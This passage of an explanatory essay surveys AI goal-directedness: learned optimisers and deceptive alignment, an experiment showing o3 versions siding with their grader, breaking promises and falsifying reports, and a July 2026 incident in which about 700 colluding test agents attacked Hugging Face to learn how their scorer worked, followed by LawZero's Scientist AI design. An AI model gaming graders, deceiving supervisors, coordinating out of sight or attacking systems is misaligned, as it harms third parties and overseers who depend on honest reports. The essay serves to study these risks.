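He made an exception for opaque systems such as neural networks, and that exception now covers most of the AI that people worry about. In a sense, a network is just as predictable, because anyone with a copy can pause it and calculate the next number. But its state is a long list of unlabeled numbers, and nobody wrote the rules that connect them. Someone can calculate every step and still not know whether the network is planning a timetable or planning to get more memory. Researchers can interpret parts of such networks, but they are far from understanding them completely.

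### Learned optimisers

Evan Hubinger and four colleagues gave this worry its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training searches through possible settings of a model's parameters for ones that score well. Hubinger and his colleagues asked what would happen if the model it found also worked by searching. They called such a model a mesa-optimiser, also known as a learned optimiser.

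Training might favour learned optimisers because a general method can replace a huge number of memorised answers. A network that memorised routes through 1,000 mazes of 50 steps each would have to store 50,000 steps, which would be useless in any other maze. A method for finding paths takes up much less space and also works in new mazes.

Such a network wouldn't be dangerous, since it would only search through paths. Hubinger and colleagues were worried about the objective the model searches for. Training selects only for good behaviour in the training cases, where several objectives may lead to the same behaviour. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who plan their lives around other things and use contraception.

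Researchers have seen simple versions of this mismatch. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. This doesn't show that the agent was a learned optimiser, because a simple habit of running right would produce the same behaviour without any search.

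Hubinger and colleagues also described a worse possibility, deceptive alignment. A learned optimiser that understands it is in training might do what its developers want just to keep them from changing its objective. It would then pass every test during training, so the developers would see no sign of trouble until it behaved differently in use.

### Models that side with their grader

A model trained by reinforcement learning may come to pursue whatever it believes its grader, the program that scores its outputs, will reward. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research studied this objective, which they call reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one whose goal is to do what the developers intended.

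To tell the two apart, the team gave models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If f is a style, such as double quotation marks, the difference between the copies is

R(grader likes f, users dislike it) − R(grader dislikes f, users like it),

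where R is how often the model uses f. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. Each side of the conflict had about 4,600 documents. The team didn't simply state the preferences in a prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. According to OpenAI, models' awareness that they are in an evaluation has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

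The team first checked the method on three versions of an open model, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right target in most cases, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four coding tests.

They then applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They made 36 copies of each with different beliefs and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those three instead, the results changed much less over the run. This suggests the later models hadn't just become better at absorbing documents.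 The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the team also tested honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. Half the copies learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and half learned the opposite. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

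| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The odds are the chance of breaking the promise divided by the chance of keeping it. For the late version, they are 0.87/0.13 = 6.7 when it believes the grader rewards completion and 0.09/0.91 = 0.1 when it believes the grader rewards honesty. The first belief made little difference, because the late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents. The second belief made it usually keep its promise. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second task, in which the model has to falsify reports to succeed.

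They also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points on one coding style. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The team also cite supporting evidence from inside a model. Anthropic found that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it.

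The experiment shows that a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader, but not why. The model may pursue a high score for its own sake, or it may satisfy the grader to protect some other objective, as in deceptive alignment. The versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe a product that people use. Højmark and colleagues doubt that ordinary safety training would solve the problem, because a model that correctly guesses what the graders want gets the highest score, leaving nothing for the training to correct.

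The effect may not be general either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a small course project, but Olmo's training is unusually well documented, so comparing it with o3's could help researchers find out why the results differ.

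### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Variety in the training tasks is a likely cause of goal pursuit. A habit such as writing short functions helps with some tasks, but working out what the grader will reward helps with almost all of them. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that, for this reason, more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

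A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Each of N kinds of task has its own useful habit, and reward-seeking works for all of them but starts with only a millionth of the weight of any one habit. In each round, training adds 2 per cent to the weight of every strategy that works on that round's task. After 1,000 rounds, divided equally among the kinds of task, reward-seeking has grown 1,000 times and each habit only 1,000/N times. The weight of reward-seeking relative to a habit is then

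1.02^(1,000 − 1,000/N) ÷ 1,000,000.

With one kind of task, this is still a millionth. With two kinds it is about a fiftieth, and with ten it is about 55. The three cases differ only in the variety of tasks, with the same amount of training in each.

The calculation assumes that what the model learns about pleasing the grader on one task carries over to the others. It also assumes that training can strengthen strategies the model hasn't tried, but in reality the model may never try a very rare strategy, so training would have no chance to strengthen it. In *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can win out from a lower starting probability if training is varied enough, and each tenfold drop in that probability requires roughly the same multiple of extra variety.

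Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, makes this kind of reasoning more formal. It introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which the team tested on several models and training set-ups. They predict that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

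Doing what the user wants also works almost everywhere, so variety alone doesn't explain why a model would learn to please the grader instead. The grader's mistakes could explain it, because whenever a grader accepts an unintended solution, a reward-seeking model can earn points that a model following the user's intention can't. If this is right, developers who fix their graders also weaken the pressure towards reward-seeking, though they would have to find the flaws before the model did.

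Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour, all of which lead to behaviour that training reinforces. Its author thinks it is far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because some training techniques can help better motivations score nearly as well.

### Text predictors that imitate agents

A model can also produce goal-directed text without learning a goal from rewards. A model trained only to predict text does best by continuing each text as its author would. Much of what people write is meant to achieve something, and some of it describes AI systems pursuing goals. If a story features a computer short of processing power, a likely continuation may have the computer break into a data centre. The model gains nothing from the break-in, because its score depends only on how well it predicts the words.

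The prediction is harmless as text, but a scaffold may run the model's words as commands. A model playing a computer that needs processing power could then do real damage. Højmark and colleagues had to guard against imitation in their experiment, so their documents described only what the grader rewards and never how AI models behave. Otherwise, a model might simply copy the models it had read about.

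An imitated goal is usually easier to remove than a learned one, because a different prompt may be enough to replace it. This is less true of long tasks, where the scaffold keeps giving the model its own earlier text. If that text contains a plan, the most likely continuation is the plan's next step.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In a striking case of AI systems pursuing a score, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, alongside reports by two independent research firms (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

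One of these reports is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

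The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They could not pass honestly, which left only the scorer to work on. They also believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they went to great lengths to get round this check, although as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put it in place. The agents' behaviour followed their beliefs about the scorer, as it did in the experiments on o3, even though the beliefs were wrong.

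A simple desire for a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did, since some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. METR's conclusions about motives are also tentative. The three investigators had more than a thousand very long records and left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small part of the agents' activity.

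The break-in shows that systems working for a score may treat the scorer as part of the problem to be solved, including parts of it that belong to somebody else. It is weak evidence about tools, because OpenAI had built these systems as agents that could run commands and work for days. One of the models was known inside the company for its persistence. A program that returns one answer and stops could not have joined an attack, however much it favoured the grader.

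But taking away a model's ability to act doesn't change what its training has rewarded. In the simplest o3 experiment, the model only had to answer a question with a short program. It had no supervisor to deceive and no computer to break into, but the late version still tended to write in the style it thought the grader would like.

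## Designs that aim to leave goals out or keep them small

Training that rewards the effects of a model's answers can teach the model to please its grader. One remedy is to stop rewarding those effects. Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the most detailed attempt to do this. One part of the system would come up with theories that explain the data, and the other would answer questions by working out what those theories imply. They suggested using it to help human scientists, check the actions of less trustworthy AI agents, and help researchers build even more capable AI safely.

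The July 2026 safety case is mostly equations, while the 2025 proposal had none. Many of the safety case's authors work at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build the system.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goals, and the range of actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. The researchers argue that removing any one of the three greatly reduces the danger, since an intelligent system without goals, for example, has no reason to use its abilities in any particular direction. They want Scientist AI to be highly intelligent but have no goals and few available actions.

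### From text to probabilities

The system processes information in four stages.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualisation | "The drug works", from a company's website | "The company said on its website in March that the drug works" |
| Predictor | A question, such as whether the drug works | A probability |
| Explainer | The same question | Statements that could help to answer it |
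| Scaffold with guardrail | The probability | The probability, or a refusal to answer |

Contextualisation sorts training data into facts and claims. It treats direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven theorems as facts. It records everything else as a claim somebody made, with the source, place and date. For example, "the Earth is flat" is false, but it is true that the Flat Earth Society has claimed it. If such claims flooded the internet, an ordinary language model might start to repeat them, whereas Fornasiere and colleagues expect a model trained on contextualised data to learn more about the people who make them.

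The Predictor then estimates how likely a statement is to be true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A language model's probabilities instead measure how likely a text is to continue in a certain way.

By the 2026 paper's standard, the correct answer is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability obtained by updating a starting estimate, called the prior, on all the data. This probability can depend heavily on who made a claim. Suppose one in ten drugs of a certain kind works. If a company would announce success for 95 per cent of its working drugs and 90 per cent of its useless ones, an announcement raises the probability that a drug works from 10 to only 10.5 per cent. If an independent trial is positive for 90 per cent of working drugs and 5 per cent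 of useless ones, a positive result raises it from 10 to 67 per cent.

Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for questions about the whole world, so the Predictor is a neural network that approximates it. Its training loss is zero only if every answer equals the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest because they depend only on the prior, the data and the kinds of theory the system can represent, though they can still be wrong.

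Most records only report what people said, so the Predictor could learn what people say instead of what is true. To prevent this, whenever a record reports someone saying that a drug works, the Explainer must include "the drug works" among the possible explanations. The Predictor then has to give that statement a probability, although no record asserts it as a fact. Bengio and colleagues expect this to help in training because one fact can explain thousands of separate remarks.

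They present this as a premise that researchers should test, for example by checking whether answers stay the same when someone translates or rephrases the question. Such tests would expose a Predictor that reacts to wording, but might miss one that has learned the consensus of reference books, since a widespread mistake can look the same in every language.

The Explainer also helps with hard questions. Asked whether a flight will be late, it might suggest considering a storm. If the Predictor gives the storm a probability of 0.3, and lateness 0.8 with a storm and 0.1 without one, the combined answer is

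0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch, and the Predictor would judge its steps. Fornasiere and colleagues think the Explainer, which they call the generator, doesn't need to be neutral, because a neutral judge checks everything it proposes. They compare this to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover.

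Unlike a proof checker such as Lean, which applies fixed rules, the Predictor is a trained network that may have blind spots, and an Explainer that tries enough arguments may find one that exploits them. Bengio and colleagues reply that the probabilities of all the steps must be consistent with one another, and that training penalises the Predictor when they aren't. This makes a misleading argument harder to construct, but still possible.

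### The guardrail

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how likely some harmful event is if the user receives the answer and if the user receives nothing, then compares the odds. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that the steps would work. It also estimates a 30 per cent chance of harm if the user receives that answer, so the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

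The 2026 paper measures the added risk as a difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 per cent, the calculation would be

ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 3.7.

The scaffold withholds the answer if this number reaches a threshold, α. This assumes that withholding it is the safe choice. In an emergency, when a doctor may need the answer to save a patient, designers would have to set the threshold differently.

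The effects of many harmless-looking answers can also add up. Suppose α is 0.01, so each answer may raise the odds of harm by about 1 per cent. If 1,000 answers each come close to the limit and their effects accumulate, the log-odds rise by about 10 and the odds are multiplied by about 22,000. The paper therefore requires a second limit for the whole period of use. It assumes that a guardrail using the exact posterior would stay within that limit, and leaves it to whoever builds a real system to show this.

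The same guardrail could check an agent's proposed actions. The combined system would be an agent, even though the part that estimates risks is not.

### Which training is forbidden

Consequence-invariant training never rewards, penalises or selects a Predictor for the effects its answers have, or would have, once people use it. The Predictor may still learn to forecast those effects. For example, a weather model can predict that a storm will flood a town without being trained to prefer floods.

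| Training practice | Permitted? |
|---|---|
| Scoring answers against a fixed dataset | Yes |
| Asking the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers | Yes |
| Rewarding answers that users like | No |
| Rewarding success in an environment, such as profit or a won game | No |
| Keeping whichever version made the fewest errors after release | No |
| Adding observed effects to the data for a later training run | Yes, as ordinary records |

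The rule excludes the reinforcement learning that companies normally use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. It also excludes some ordinary business decisions. A company that keeps only the popular versions of its system is selecting for effects on people, even if its training code follows the rule. LawZero would have to avoid this kind of selection for as long as it updates the system.

The formal definition requires training to treat two futures alike if the prior gives them equal probability. It expresses this with swaps that exchange such futures and leave the past unchanged. If training turns one Predictor into another with some probability, it must turn the swapped version of the first into the swapped version of the second with the same probability.

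One of the paper's examples is a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. The Predictor forecasts each move, and within limits its forecasts come true, so announcing a 60 per cent chance of a move up makes the chance 60 per cent. A Predictor could therefore steer the number. Let b(z) be the forecast chance of a move up from z, minus one half. The situation is the same if someone swaps up and down, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy

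b(−z) = −b(z).

The Predictor can't steer the number towards 5 from everywhere. It would have to push the number up from both 3 and −3, but if b(3) is positive, b(−3) must be negative. It could still steer towards 0, by pushing down from 3 and up from −3, because the swap leaves 0 where it is. How much protection the rule gives depends on how many such swaps are possible, which the paper doesn't work out.

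Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry of the training process but not of each intermediate Predictor, because a half-trained network will make lopsided errors. They admit that the requirement is strong and that outsiders could hardly verify it by questioning the finished system.

### The safety theorem

With unlimited computing power, the Predictor would reach the posterior, and the system would be safe as long as a guardrail using the posterior is adequate. Real training stops earlier, so the Predictor still makes errors. The main theorem concerns the chance that those errors happen to be dangerous.

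The designers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of that event above a chosen limit, compared with never answering. The theorem then sorts all possible Predictors into bands whose members have nearly the same training loss. Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall but make different mistakes.

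R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are still random, before training. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. The theorem states that at every step of training

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is short. In each band, the original dangerous share is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so the share after training is at most C_bad times R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed that product either. The hard part is showing that the product is small.

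| R_shell | C_bad | Bound on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 1,000 | One in a billion |
| One in a trillion | One trillion | 1, which excludes nothing |
| One in a hundred | 1,000 | 10, which excludes nothing |

Bengio and colleagues think R_shell is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 healthy users over 100 risky turns of conversation each, the Predictor would have to underestimate the danger 10,000 times. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made them all would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, which is a decimal point followed by 19,999 zeros and a 1.

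They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example depends on it. Suppose that 1 per cent of Predictors have a blind spot for flattery, and that the chatbot flatters its users on every risky turn. All 10,000 mistakes then have one cause, and the dangerous share is 1 per cent, as in the last row of the table. R_shell therefore depends less on how many mistakes the harm requires than on how many separate causes those mistakes have.

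For C_bad, the argument is that consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. An appendix splits the bound for a single band into four parts:

e^(K + M + log N − S).

K measures how well the quantities that guide training happen to identify dangerous Predictors. M measures any bias in the random starting networks, N is the number of error patterns that would cause the harm, and S measures how rare each pattern is. If S is 100 and the other three terms add up to 60, the bound is e^−40, or about four in a billion billion. If they add up to 100, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. Bengio and colleagues expect S to be by far the largest term because it grows with the number of questions the Predictor can answer. But they note that S could collapse if dangerous errors hardly affect the training loss.

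Applying the theorem requires R_shell and C_bad, but the paper acknowledges that nobody can calculate either directly in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. The bands that matter most are the hardest to study, because almost no random network predicts as well as a trained one.

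### What the safety case leaves out

The theorem covers harm caused by a combination of a Predictor's own errors, but not harm caused by people who misuse correct answers. An honest Predictor could confirm that an attack on a cipher works, and an operator could switch off the guardrail. Fornasiere and colleagues want to restrict access for this reason. For a public version, they suggest allowing only factual questions and refusing questions about how an agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug.

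The theorem also doesn't cover mistakes the system makes because it has too little data or computing power to recognise a danger. It measures harm by the posterior rather than by actual outcomes, so a Predictor that recommends a poisonous chemical doesn't count as dangerous if nothing in the data suggests that the chemical is poisonous. The paper leaves open what happens when several Predictors interact, or when someone selects the training data to steer the posterior.

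Agents built on top of the Predictor need their own safety case. If someone connected the Predictor to a "master" program like Tallinn's, the whole system would pursue a goal even though the Predictor has none.

Finally, the paper only lists requirements for contextualisation. Somebody still has to write the program that decides, for an enormous collection of documents, who said what and which records count as measurements. If the program labels a company's claim as a measurement, the Predictor will treat the claim as true. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and recommend checking the data.

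### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can affect the event it is about. Suppose a bank has a 20 per cent chance of failing if its customers stay calm and a 99 per cent chance if they rush to withdraw their money. They will rush if a trusted AI puts the risk above 50 per cent. The AI's forecast would be accurate whether it was 20 per cent or 99 per cent.

A system trained on its accuracy after release would learn to prefer the second forecast. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. This error averages 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the first forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the second. The system would ruin the bank because ruin is easier to predict, even though nobody had given it a goal beyond accuracy.

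Consequence-invariant training removes this incentive because no score depends on what happens after release. The system still needs a way to choose its forecast. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested making predictions for an imaginary world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. For the bank, this gives 20 per cent if the customers would have stayed calm without the forecast. But a flood forecast made this way might predict 1,000 deaths even though the forecast will cause everyone to leave.

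The 2026 version has the Predictor answer conditional questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the system announced 20 per cent. The scaffold looks for an announcement q that equals the probability that would follow from announcing it:

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

Here y is the event, x is the background information, and do(answer = q) means that someone sets the answer to q regardless of the answer the system would otherwise have given. If several values work, the scaffold chooses among them by rules that people can inspect. For example, it might choose the value with the lowest risk of harm, which would be 20 per cent for the bank. If no value works, the scaffold can use the one that comes closest to working.

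The choice between a calm bank and a ruined one is now made in ordinary code, which is much easier to check than a network. But the scaffold can choose well only if the Predictor can accurately predict the effects of forecasts that are never released. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that real-world data show only the result of the forecast that was released.

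### Ways a goal could return

Even without rewards for outcomes, training might produce a learned optimiser with an objective of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an optimiser would have to reveal itself in the Explainer's arguments or make a coordinated series of false predictions. Training penalises false predictions, but perhaps only slightly. If a Predictor answers a trillion equally weighted questions and gives 10,000 dangerous wrong answers, each adding 1 to the total loss, its average loss rises by only a hundred-millionth. Bengio and colleagues require training to give extra weight to questions about safety. But if a billion safety questions, including those 10,000, shared a tenth of the total weight, the wrong answers would still raise the average loss by only a millionth. So the defence again depends mainly on dangerous Predictors being rare.

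A related objection is that a model may contain knowledge that never appears in its answers. Researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". A Predictor might have learned a pattern in protein shapes that indicates toxicity but that no sentence describes. The Explainer proposes only statements in words, so it can draw out only knowledge that words can express. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem. They argue that the theorem doesn't need a full solution, because it bounds the chance of dangerous answers whatever causes them. This is correct, but the safety argument then depends entirely on R_shell and C_bad again.

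Critics on AI safety forums doubt that the distinction from reinforcement learning will hold once the system is highly capable, and the 2026 paper gives their doubt some support. To answer a very hard question, the system may need to run code, search databases and try many lines of argument, and it has to learn which are worth trying. The paper allows a learned component to choose among tools if success means a lower training loss J rather than an effect in the world. But strengthening choices that improve a score is reinforcement learning in the broad sense.

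The score is still different. J depends on the answers and a fixed dataset, so computing it is more like checking a proof than counting profits. That removes the reward for changing the world, but it may not remove every reason to use the world's resources. A component that can run code might get a lower loss by obtaining more computing power, as the chess engine in the earlier thought experiment won more games by taking memory from other programs. The designers would need to limit the component's access to other machines as well as choose the right score. Bengio and colleagues say that training the Predictor itself on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure they want to exclude, and that their analysis wouldn't apply to a Predictor trained that way.

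### Progress at LawZero

There is no experimental evidence yet that a Scientist AI would be accurate or safe. In late November 2026, the main experiment on LawZero's *Research* page was about existing language models. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families while the models processed one sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models often identified it perfectly. This result might mean that a model could notice signs of being in training, but the experiment doesn't test the Predictor.

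Companies are already selling powerful agents, so the design may not be ready in time. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA and called it essential for training and evaluating the main components at scale. In September, according to LawZero (2026), Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*).

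The design makes it hard to save time by building on other companies' work. According to the 2026 paper, the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, because such models have already learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues still think that starting from one would be a useful experiment, because it could show whether the method improves safety and accuracy. A guardrail might also be ready before a complete Scientist AI, but to judge a very capable agent's plans, it would need to understand their consequences about as well as the agent does.

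### Goals with limits

Other designs accept that a system will have a goal and try to keep the goal small. Drexler pointed out in his 2019 report that ordinary tasks come with limits on time, space and resources. A firm that orders a bridge wants it in one place, by a certain date and within a budget. If an AI system's objective includes those limits, taking over more resources makes its result worse.

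A limited goal doesn't by itself limit the effort an agent spends on it. In Bostrom's example, an agent is built to make exactly ten paperclips. Suppose success is worth 1 point and nothing else counts. The agent will buy another sensor if it raises the probability that its count is right from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, because that adds 0.0009 points. If each sensor also subtracts 0.001 points, the agent stops instead. A deadline would also stop it, unless it found a way to keep working afterwards.

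But the limits are part of the success criterion, so a search can exploit their flaws too. If the budget counts only money, a system may use other people's computers for free. A time limit on the work doesn't limit its effects, since a program can release a computer virus in a minute. Limits that ordinary code enforces from outside, such as a cap on memory or a closed network connection, are more dependable than limits that the system only scores itself on. Enforced limits work best for tasks that can be done in a small space, such as searching for a proof.

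### Learners that know very little

In a 2015 technical report, *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler proposed limiting what a system knows. MDL stands for minimum description length, the principle of preferring the shortest adequate description. People would let AI improvement produce a very good learner, then look for the shortest program that could still learn as well. They would teach this distilled learner only what it needed for a particular problem and track how much information they gave it.

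A program of a million bytes can't contain an encyclopedia of a billion words, even compressed. It could hold a general method for solving problems but few facts about people, computers or politics. It would have to learn that its operators exist before it could plan a way around them. This ignorance would provide much of the protection that readers of Armstrong's essay wanted for their "Math Oracle".

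Distillation may fail to remove a harmful tendency, because the tendency may take up much less space than an encyclopedia. A rule such as "get more memory whenever possible" is only a few words long, and a good learner might work out the rest from the problems it receives. A distilled learner could work on a theorem with only the axioms, but it would have to learn about people to design a hospital. Even in mathematics, the systems that solve the hardest problems in 2026 include general language models that contain many facts, so it is unclear how much ability would remain after distillation.

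### A learner with no use for the outside world

Michael Cohen, a co-author of both Scientist AI papers, took almost the opposite approach in earlier work with Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes a learner that maximises reward, but in a setting where power over the outside world can't increase that reward.

The learner communicates only with a human operator in a sealed room. The operator gives it a task, reads its answers and enters a reward. Opening the door ends the episode, and the learner tries to maximise reward only in the current episode. Anything it caused outside the room, such as the takeover of a bank, would come too late to affect that reward, so it would gain nothing from planning it.

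This works only if the learner understands its situation correctly. It might instead come to believe that its reward depends on what someone does to the computer's records a year later. Both theories would fit all the rewards it had seen so far, but the second would give it a reason to influence the outside world. The learner therefore favours theories that need less memory to compute. Cohen and his co-authors assume that the mistaken theories need more memory, because such theories have to model the world outside the room as well as events inside it.

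Their proof requires that this assumption holds, that the true environment is among the theories the learner considers, and that the penalty on memory is strong enough. Under these conditions, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, the learner eventually stops using theories that give it a reason to seek outside power. It also learns to collect at least as much reward as a human mentor, who sometimes takes over to help it explore.

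The theorem guarantees good behaviour only asymptotically, after enough episodes. It gives no useful limit on how many are needed, and the learner could be dangerous before then. The algorithm also needs far too much computing power to run in practice. The room has to be sealed well enough that nothing the learner does can reach the outside and return before the door opens. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a plan is safe to carry out once the operator has left the room with it.

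## Whether tools lose out to agents

A safe tool does little good if everyone buys agents instead. Gwern Branwen, a writer who follows machine learning closely, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools because people will find them more useful and they will be more intelligent.

### People want results

Gwern's economic argument starts from the premise that customers want results more than advice. Drivers want to get to their destination, preferably without driving, and good directions are only a means to that. An investor would rather have the profit than excellent advice about a price that will change within microseconds.

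Advice also takes time to read. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how much this matters. If human review takes up a share h of the total time, and AI comes to do the rest s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s),

which is always less than 1/h. If review takes half the time, even infinitely fast AI can at most double the speed. For example, suppose an AI system takes 60 minutes to write a report and a person takes 60 minutes to check it.

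| Speed of the AI | Total time with review | Total time without review | Gain from dropping the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 2 times as fast |
| 10 times faster | 66 minutes | 6 minutes | 11 times as fast |
| 100 times faster | 60.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 101 times as fast |

As the AI improves, keeping a human reviewer costs a company more. At some point the company may drop the reviewer even if this leads to more mistakes. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where no firm could put many people in the loop and stay profitable, so people struggle to step in when a program goes wrong.

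The reviewer may also stop adding anything useful. In advanced chess, where a person and a program play as a team, people helped for years by choosing among the moves their programs suggested. From around 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

A company can turn a tool into an agent without changing what its users see. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what each person would watch next. It then used reinforcement learning to also take into account the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said the new system could "lead the users toward a different state".

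The argument is weaker where review takes little of the total time. If a doctor spends an hour checking a plan for six months of treatment, leaving her out saves little time. The argument also fails where a program can do the checking. Lean can check a proof without a mathematician reading it, and the system that found the proof doesn't need to act on anything.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, accept that AI could in theory become superhuman without being an agent. But human feedback is slow and expensive, and they expect that pressure to reduce it will make AI more autonomous. They think the systems with the most impact will probably be fully autonomous agents. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies under this pressure.

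### Whether agents also learn better

Gwern considers his second argument more important. A system learns more from the same resources if it can choose what to look at, how long to think, which data to study and which experiments to run.

Suppose a laboratory wants to find the melting point of a new plastic to within one degree, and knows it lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees. The researchers need 999 tests if they have to choose all the temperatures in advance, but only 10 if they can choose each one after seeing the previous result, because they can start at 500 degrees and halve the remaining range with each test.

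Some things are almost impossible to learn from a fixed dataset. Gwern imagines a robot arm learning to grip objects from a record of random movements. Gripping takes a long series of precise movements, so the record would probably contain no successful grip. An arm that can experiment could repeat its closest attempts and improve on them. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that never appeared in those games.

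However, Gwern uses the word "action" very broadly. His list includes attention, the mechanism by which a neural network concentrates on some parts of its input, which nearly every large language model uses. The procedure for finding the melting point also makes choices, but it takes only a few lines of code, and nothing in it would lead it to change the plastic. His examples make a strong case that systems should choose their own data and calculations, but a much weaker case that a system has to be goal-directed in the sense of seeking effects on the world.

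Gwern would reply that there is no hard boundary between the two. Many layers lie between the core of an algorithm and the outside world, and the more of them the algorithm can control, the more it can do. The chess engine that took memory from other programs is an example. But engineers can create a boundary where there is no natural one, for example by capping the engine's memory.

Events since then support him on training. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. Growth sped up in 2024, around the time companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training.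 GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of overall capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

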